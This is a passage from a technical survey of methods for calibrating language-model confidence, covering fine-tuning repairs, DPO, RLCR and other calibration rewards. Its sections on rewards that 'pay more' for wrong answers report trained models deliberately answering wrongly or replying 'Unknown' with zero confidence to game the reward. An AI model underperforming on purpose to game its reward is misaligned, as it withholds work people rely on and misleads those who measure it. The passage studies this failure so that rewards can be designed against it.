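Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vicuna had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other three through DPO. They measured confidence as the normalized probability of the answer letter the model chose. On a mixture of general, medical and science questions, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.22% to 20.10%.

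The researchers chose the four models for their poor calibration, so these figures don't describe preference-trained models in general. They found that the official version of Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated and used another developer's version instead.

To repair calibration, they fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. The loss is the same logarithmic scoring rule that Self-Knowledge Tuning applies to "True" and "False", so it penalizes confident errors heavily.

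The researchers compared this with temperature scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and divides its raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant of 2, for example, changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two options to 0.91 and 0.09. The chosen option stays the same, so accuracy does too. The last three columns below show ECE on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the researchers left out of the training data.

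| Model | Accuracy: before | Repaired | ECE: before | Temperature scaling | Repaired | ARC, ECE: before | Temperature scaling | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62.3% | 64.1% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
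| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The repair lowered ECE to between 2.39% and 6.51% on the first set of questions, with slightly higher accuracy. On ARC-Challenge it still helped all four models, but temperature scaling did as well for Llama and better for Vicuna. The main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether the repaired models also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

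### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

To explain why the repair didn't reduce accuracy, Xiao, Hou and colleagues divide models into two regimes. The boundary is the accuracy of the most accurate model that current methods could produce with an ECE of zero. If that accuracy is 60%, a model at or below 60% is "calibratable", meaning it can in principle reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above 60% is "non-calibratable", meaning it would have to lose some accuracy to be perfectly calibrated. The researchers prove that the lowest achievable calibration error for a non-calibratable model is at most twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the boundary, so at most 0.20 for a model with 70% accuracy.

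The second regime exists by definition, since the threshold is the highest accuracy compatible with zero ECE. High accuracy doesn't itself prevent calibration, because a model that answered every question correctly with confidence 1 would be perfectly calibrated. The limit has to come from what a particular kind of model can learn, and the researchers leave open how to find the threshold for a real model.

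A more aggressive version of their training, which also taught the model to predict the words of the questions, raised accuracy to between 60% and 85%. It made calibration poor until the researchers added a penalty for calibration error, which kept ECE between 0.047 and 0.099. When they trained on the penalty alone, ECE fell to near zero, but the model guessed at random and its accuracy was 25%. Most of the accuracy gain from the aggressive version was specific to the training material. Llama's accuracy rose by 21 points on the first set of questions but by only two on ARC-Challenge.

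### A less successful rerun

Some of the same researchers later got much worse results from the repair. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, applied it to the same four models with different training settings and a different mixture of questions. When they trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, ECE was about 0.24 for every model. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 points in the original experiment, so the models may have been trained too hard on the correct letters. That would fit the idea that training for higher accuracy can worsen calibration.

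In the main experiment, the models were trained on general instructions and then tested on multiple-choice questions. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), with accuracy in the last two columns.

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | 2025 repair | CALM | Accuracy: before | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
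| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

The 2025 repair and temperature scaling each made two of the four models worse. A constant that corrects overconfidence on one kind of question can be wrong for another.

CALM trains the model on correct answers while adjusting a scale and an offset for each token to spread the model's predictions as evenly as possible. This improved calibration for all four models, although Mistral lost eight points of accuracy. Spreading the predictions doesn't involve checking whether answers are right, so it helps only if the model starts out overconfident. It would make an underconfident model even less confident.

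Jin and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, using sampling agreement to measure confidence. Before any repair, the four models had an average ECE of 0.085, about half their average of 0.171 on multiple-choice questions. The 2025 repair raised it to 0.111 even with the best setting for each model, while CALM lowered it to 0.067. The questions differed as well as the measure, but the result suggests that sampling agreement can be better calibrated than letter probabilities.

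### Three training methods on the same data

Xie and colleagues compared training methods more directly by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, using 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks. The data included "Yes" or "No" verdicts on the model's own right and wrong answers. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt, rewards the correct ones, and makes answers that score above the group's average more probable.

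| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best for both calibration and discrimination. DPO improved calibration much less, lowering ECE from 0.163 to 0.117, and it worsened discrimination, with AUROC falling from 0.806 to 0.785. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and its confidence had collapsed toward 0 and 1, so the experiment can't show how DPO affects a well-calibrated model.

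Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE after DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is too high. Higher accuracy can't explain the TriviaQA results, where accuracy fell by about one point and ECE still dropped from 0.255 to 0.172. The TriviaQA confidence figures suggest another reason. The researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups, and the table shows three of them.

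| Group | Starting model: accuracy | Confidence | Supervised: accuracy | Confidence | DPO: accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 34% | 0.977 | 23% | 0.312 | 27% | 0.000 |
| Fifth | 45% | 1.000 | 44% | 0.457 | 42% | 0.294 |
| Sixth | 59% | 1.000 | 64% | 0.644 | 62% | 1.000 |

After supervised fine-tuning, confidence rises gradually with accuracy. After DPO, it still jumps abruptly from near 0 to near 1, but the jump is now in a better place, where about half of the answers are right. This is roughly what the earlier formula implies for $\beta=0.05$, the value Xie and colleagues used. If the model starts from even odds and can't tell a group of answers apart, the best confidence under DPO is 0.9997 when 60% of them are right and 0.0003 when 40% are.

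Most of the drop in average AUROC came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed. The way the researchers built the preference pairs may have contributed. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they paired each correct answer with an empty string as the rejected answer. Training on these pairs rewards the model for answering but gives it no wrong solutions to learn from.

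*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a slightly lower average ECE after DPO (0.101) than after supervised fine-tuning alone (0.112). But its confidence figures come from verifiers and judges, so they are weak evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, but its effect on accuracy depends on whose answers the model trains on. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the model trained on the solutions supplied with the dataset, and rose to 94.6% when it trained on correct solutions it had written itself.

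The repair also made confidence thresholds usable. In the system that looks up documents when confidence is low, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed the number of lookups with the original model, but with the repaired model it raised the share of questions with a lookup from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model's system looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up documents for every question. All these tests used the same tasks as the training, so they don't show whether the repair would work on unfamiliar questions.

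### Fewer flagged errors after DPO

A model's verdicts on its own work can also change after DPO. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems and then check each answer, ending with "PASS" or "FAIL". They used DPO with $\beta=0.1$ to train one copy on pairs of right and wrong solutions and another on pairs of right and wrong verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
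|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before training and about 45% afterward. Even training on correct verdicts made it miss more errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training increases a model's confidence in its output.

The percentages come from small samples, with 40 of 59 errors before training, 21 of 47 after training on solutions and 19 of 41 after training on verdicts. Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. The models also made different errors. Training on solutions made the model more accurate, and its remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot.

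Both trained models also flagged fewer right answers, so part of the change is a greater tendency to answer "PASS". According to counts implied by the table, about half of the answers flagged "FAIL" before training were wrong (40 of 79). The share was 40% after training on solutions (21 of 52) and 68% after training on verdicts (19 of 28). Training on solutions seems to have made the checks less informative. Training on verdicts made the model less likely to flag an answer, but its flags became more reliable.

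### Pairs that compare confidence

DPO has a different effect when the two sides of a pair contain the same claims with different confidence. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its answer as a list of claims, each with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. They built the pairs as follows:

1. The model answers a question, listing its claims and confidence figures.
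2. A separate program checks each claim against retrieved evidence.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, corrects the confidence figures and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims alone. Supported claims get more than 0.8, claims with inconclusive evidence about 0.5, and unsupported claims a figure near 0.
4. DPO treats the corrected version as preferred and the original as rejected.

The final stage used GRPO to make the claims more accurate. The researchers excluded the confidence figures and the reasoning about confidence from the reward, so this stage would not undo the earlier training.

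| Stage | FactBench: claims right | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Biographies: claims right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| After DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| After the last stage | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 |

DPO improved discrimination on both biographies and FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts. It also raised AUROC from 0.598 to 0.656 on a third set, of long factual questions. Calibration improved on biographies, where ECE fell by 0.243, more than half its earlier value. Higher accuracy explains some of this drop, but accuracy rose by only 0.155. On FactBench, ECE did not improve and the Brier score got worse. After DPO, a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy would have had a better Brier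 score than the model's own confidence estimates on both tests, scoring 0.144 on FactBench and 0.228 on biographies.

These results depend partly on what the preference pairs compare. When a pair compares two answers, DPO changes the probabilities of those answers. If those probabilities serve as the confidence measure, pushing them toward 0 and 1 damages calibration. When a pair compares confidence figures instead, DPO changes which figure the model writes. The model may become almost certain to write "0.5", but the confidence it reports is still 0.5.

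This doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose 80% of the claims in a group are right, but the model can't tell which. A proper scoring rule would favor a confidence of 0.8 for each claim. In the preference pairs, the preferred figure is high for the 80% that are right and near 0 for the rest, so DPO pushes the model toward writing the high figure every time. That may be why ECE didn't improve on FactBench, where most claims were right. When Liu and Wang replaced DPO with GRPO and a reward based on the Brier score, they got the opposite result, with ECE falling to 0.136 and AUROC hardly changing, at 0.602.

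*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses DPO to make a model's stated confidence match the confidence implied by its token probabilities, without checking whether the answers are right. If those probabilities are too high, the stated confidence will be too.

Zhang and colleagues' pairs for short answers and biographies compare one text with another, so they don't teach the generator to express doubt. Nikazad and Ramanujan's training on solutions is the closest match among these experiments. It raised accuracy, but the model then flagged fewer of its errors. One possible remedy is to repeat Self-Knowledge Tuning after DPO, using the generator's new answers. The tuning loss fits confidence directly, and Xie and colleagues' supervised training on similar verdicts worked well on familiar tasks. But repeating the tuning would again require questions with known answers.

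## Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. This reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess gets as much as an answer the model had good reason to give. Developers can also improve calibration by having the model state its confidence with each answer and basing the reward on both the answer and the stated confidence.

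### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. Answering then earns, on average,

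$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. With a 60% chance it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. The score that Terven and colleagues used to test abstention is the same rule multiplied by $1-t$.

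Kalai and colleagues propose that the prompt state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise a model cannot adjust its caution to the penalty, and a model that does best under one penalty may do badly under another.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this check reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

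Stating the rule did not by itself make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often at higher thresholds, but Kalai and colleagues found that without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have scored.

### A reward for honest confidence

A threshold only separates answers worth giving from those worth withholding. To train a model to state an exact figure, developers can use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which favors honest figures. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add such a rule to the usual reward. Their method is called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". If $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

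$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

The second term is the squared error that the Brier score averages. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The first part disappears if the model honestly states $c=p$. The second part remains however honest the model is, because nobody can predict an uncertain outcome perfectly. Subtracting both from the expected correctness reward, $p$, gives

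$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

An honest model's expected reward is therefore $p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09, so the model should give the more likely answer. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of being right is better on average. But the incentive is weak on very hard questions, because a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary reward.

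### When a wrong answer pays more

Because of the leftover error, $p(1-p)$, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The error is largest for a 50% guess and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. If the reward consists only of the Brier term, an honest 50% guess has an expected reward of −0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

Adding the correctness reward fixes this only if the Brier term isn't too large. With the Brier term multiplied by $k$, an honest model expects

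$$p-k\,p(1-p)=p\,\bigl(1-k(1-p)\bigr)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below $1-1/k$. For $k=2$, giving up pays on every question where the chance of success is under 50%, and for $k=4$ the limit is 75%. The table compares the honest model's expected reward with the 0 points it could get by giving up. The last column replaces the squared error with a logarithmic rule, which adds $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

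| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Brier term doubled | Brier term alone | Correctness and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0.30 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. For smooth functions, a model can't gain by being dishonest or by giving up if and only if three conditions hold:

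1. $\dfrac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\dfrac{g'(c)}{c}$ for every $c$ between 0 and 1.
2. This ratio is never positive.
3. As $c$ approaches 0, $f(c)$ is at least as large as $g(c)$.

The first condition comes from requiring that the expected reward, $p f(c)+(1-p)g(c)$, be flat at $c=p$. The second makes that point a maximum and ensures that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The third ensures that the reward encourages effort to answer correctly. When a model honestly reports $c=p$, its expected reward changes with its chance of success $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, so the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as for a wrong one with the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, checking this at the lowest confidence is enough.

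With a Brier term multiplied by $k$, the rewards near zero confidence are $1-k$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the third condition holds only if $k$ is at most 1. The logarithmic rule fails this condition at any weight, because $\ln c$ falls without limit as $c$ approaches 0. A developer can fix this by giving the rule a small weight and setting a minimum confidence. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward meets all three conditions, but its ratio is zero everywhere, so every confidence figure earns the same reward. If the ratio is always negative, reporting honest confidence is the only way to maximize expected reward.

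Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the threshold penalties. Averaging the threshold score over many values of $t$ always produces a reward that meets the conditions. RLCR's reward is the average score when a program draws a hidden threshold $t$ with density $2(1-t)$ and counts the model's answer only if its stated confidence is above $t$. For example, a right answer with confidence 0.5 counts in three-quarters of the draws and earns 0.75 on average, which matches the RLCR formula.

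### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues tested whether models find these loopholes by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different rewards. They used two sets of math problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with several documents. In one version, they removed two documents at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

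| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier term doubled | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
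| Brier term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term alone, the model stopped giving correct answers. Doubling the Brier term had more varied effects. On modified HotpotQA, it reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model gave up mainly where it was likely to fail. Trained models sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer could miss that a model was giving up on hard questions if it got better at easy ones at the same time.

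Doubling the Brier term did almost no harm on BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, although the model got most of the hard BigMath problems wrong. The theory shows when giving up would earn a higher reward, but not whether the model will learn to give up during training. Tan and colleagues do not establish why doubling the term does harm in some cases and not others.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results either. The Brier term penalizes confidence that is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low equally, but other rewards that meet the conditions penalize one kind of error more. Models trained with those rewards generally leaned toward the error with the smaller penalty. The reward that most discouraged overconfidence also lowered accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems to 29.2%, even though it creates no incentive to answer wrongly.

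### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For a third of the questions, the text included both relevant paragraphs, for a third it included one, and for a third it included neither. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, and with a classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. They also tested all three on six other datasets, including trivia, science and math.

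| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model had an AUROC of 0.50 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, equal to its error rate. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would get the same figures. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while losing about one point of accuracy. It improved less at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, while a constant forecast equal to its accuracy would have scored about 0.24. On the other datasets, RLCR was still the best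 of the four, but its ECE of 0.21 was large.

The researchers repeated the training on 15,000 math problems. ECE on math tests was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%). Here the separate classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR ranked them about as well as the classifier when the model was first trained on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. However, this warm-up reduced accuracy on non-math questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

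Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the reasoning to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR scores each answer separately, so its reward doesn't directly require a model's confidence in different answers to be consistent. If only one of several answers can be right, the model's confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was still giving too much confidence to contradictory answers.

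### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model generates each answer first and the answer is then held fixed. Reinforcement learning changes only the confidence the model writes, a whole number from 0 to 10 that is rescaled to a value $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, with $c$ kept slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the reward stays finite. If training could also change the answers, the model could get a high reward by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting low confidence. Because the answers are fixed, it can improve its reward only by changing its confidence.

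They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA for seven days on a single graphics processor. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The table compares the result with other ways of getting confidence estimates from the same model, including a probe of its hidden states.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| P(True) | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.113 | 0.821 |
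| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

After training, the model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the probe and ranked answers better. It also beat sampling agreement without needing several answers per question. Not every model reached near-perfect calibration. ECE after training was 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. Discrimination was high for all four additional models, with AUROC between 0.865 and 0.907.

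Bani-Harouni and colleagues then gave the TriviaQA-trained model multiple-choice questions. On medical exams, ECE fell from 0.448 before training to 0.115 after, and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On everyday reasoning questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but ECE didn't improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after). Training on TriviaQA therefore improved how well the model's confidence ranked its answers on both tests, but improved its calibration only on the medical exams.

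### Low confidence that training never tries

A reward can only teach a model about responses that it produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models rarely state low confidence before this kind of training begins. They sampled ten responses to each math training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered around a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

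To see why this slows learning, suppose the model writes the figure $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that figure and $J$ is the average over all figures, the training signal for raising or lowering $\pi_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose a model's answers in some group are right 30% of the time, and it writes "0.9" as its confidence for 98% of them and "0.3" for 2%. Under the Brier reward, "0.3" has the higher expected reward, −0.21 against −0.57. But the training signal for "0.3" is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward, which is only 0.02 × 0.353, or about 0.007. If the model wrote each figure half the time, the signal would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. With eight sampled responses per question, the number Wang and colleagues used, a figure written 2% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing.

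When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a small set of confidence values and could lower its average confidence by shifting among them, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a difficult set of math problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

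The flat AUROC curve probably makes RLCR look worse than it was. In the final tests, the trained model's AUROC averaged 0.824 over eight math benchmarks, compared with 0.719 for the original model. The small drop in confidence between the two tests is better evidence of the problem, since it shows that the trained model still didn't adjust its confidence enough for difficulty.

### Teaching a range of confidence first

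The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).
3. The program selects equal numbers of responses for every target value.
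4. The model trains on the target confidence for all the selected responses, but on the reasoning and answers only for correct ones, so it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.4. The right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4 (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), but right answers now have higher targets than wrong ones. The selection step matters because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, from questions the model always got wrong or always got right.

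Because the model learns to reproduce the targets as text, when it can't tell which answers are right it may write "0.7" in 40% of cases and "0.2" in the other 60%, rather than 0.4 every time. That would be a poor final result, but it is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, because the model produces both high and low figures and the reward can favor the better ones.

Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods on eight math benchmarks and eight other question sets. For Rewarding Doubt, they first trained the model for correctness and then trained its confidence. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

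| Training | Math: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other questions: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.811 | 0.169 | 43.7% | 0.699 | 0.240 |
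| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.870 | 0.143 | 45.6% | 0.739 | 0.189 |

CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five methods on both groups of questions. Used alone, it calibrated the model on math about as well as RLCR did, but it worsened discrimination on other kinds of questions, lowering AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss. Using CalibSFT before RLCR also made confidence follow difficulty more closely. Across the eight math benchmarks, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.77 for RLCR alone.

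The researchers also varied the confidence scale. With CalibSFT followed by RLCR, AUROC on math was 0.796 when the model could write only "low", "medium" or "high", 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, 0.861 with probabilities in steps of 0.05, and 0.863 with probabilities to two decimal places. So a model trained to use the whole scale benefits from finer steps, but the gains shrink as the steps get smaller.

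### Comparison with Self-Knowledge Tuning

Like Self-Knowledge Tuning (SK-Tuning), all of these methods need questions with known answers. They differ in how they use the marked answers and in what they train.

| Method | Marked answers | What training changes | Form of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Tuning | 30 fixed answers to each of 82,362 prompts | A separate evaluator's True/False verdicts | P(True) |
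| RLCR | New answers throughout training, to 20,000 HotpotQA questions or 15,000 math problems | The model's answers and its confidence | Stated figure |
| Rewarding Doubt | New answers throughout training, to TriviaQA questions | The model's confidence only | Stated figure |
| CalibSFT | 50 fixed answers per question, from a pool of 36,915 math questions | The model's answers and its confidence, before reinforcement learning | Stated figure |

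RLCR scores new answers as the model trains, so the model's confidence has to match its current answers even as it becomes more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) changes the generator but not the evaluator.

SK-Tuning has an advantage when a model starts out overconfident. Its loss uses the probabilities of both "True" and "False" for every answer, so training can favor an unlikely verdict without the model having to produce it first. Reinforcement learning on stated confidence can reward low confidence only when the model happens to state it. CalibSFT addresses this problem.

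Stated confidence could also be used to choose between answers to the same question, as DPO labels require. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from the RLCR model and took a vote, weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence in it. This chose the right answer more often than an unweighted vote or taking the answer with the highest confidence. This suggests that confidence and agreement among answers carry different information, and that picking the top-scoring answer, as Zhang and colleagues' labeling does, may discard some of it.

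The separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiments comes closest to a direct comparison with SK-Tuning. Like SK-Tuning, it started from a base model and learned to judge marked answers with a logarithmic loss, but it was given the reasoning as well as the answer. RLCR had a higher AUROC than the classifier on HotpotQA (0.69 against 0.66) and a larger lead on unfamiliar datasets (0.68 against 0.58). On math, the classifier ranked answers clearly better, and the two had the same ECE. A separate evaluator can therefore judge answers better on familiar problems, but it requires training and running a second large model.

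## Errors that self-evaluation misses

A language model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows few signs of uncertainty. Its sampled answers agree, its token probabilities are high, and it often judges the answer to be true, so these signals make the error hard to tell from a correct answer. Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not help, since Yax and colleagues found that confidence stayed high on many unfamiliar questions that the trained models reliably got wrong.

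### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well standard methods find them. An error is self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing as that answer. The study counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

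The exact counts depend on the sampling setting, and the researchers used one that favors probable tokens. Under that setting, a one-word answer with a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative would come up about 94% of the time, and all 15 samples would agree in about 40% of cases. Some of the errors the researchers counted as self-consistent would therefore vary under ordinary sampling.

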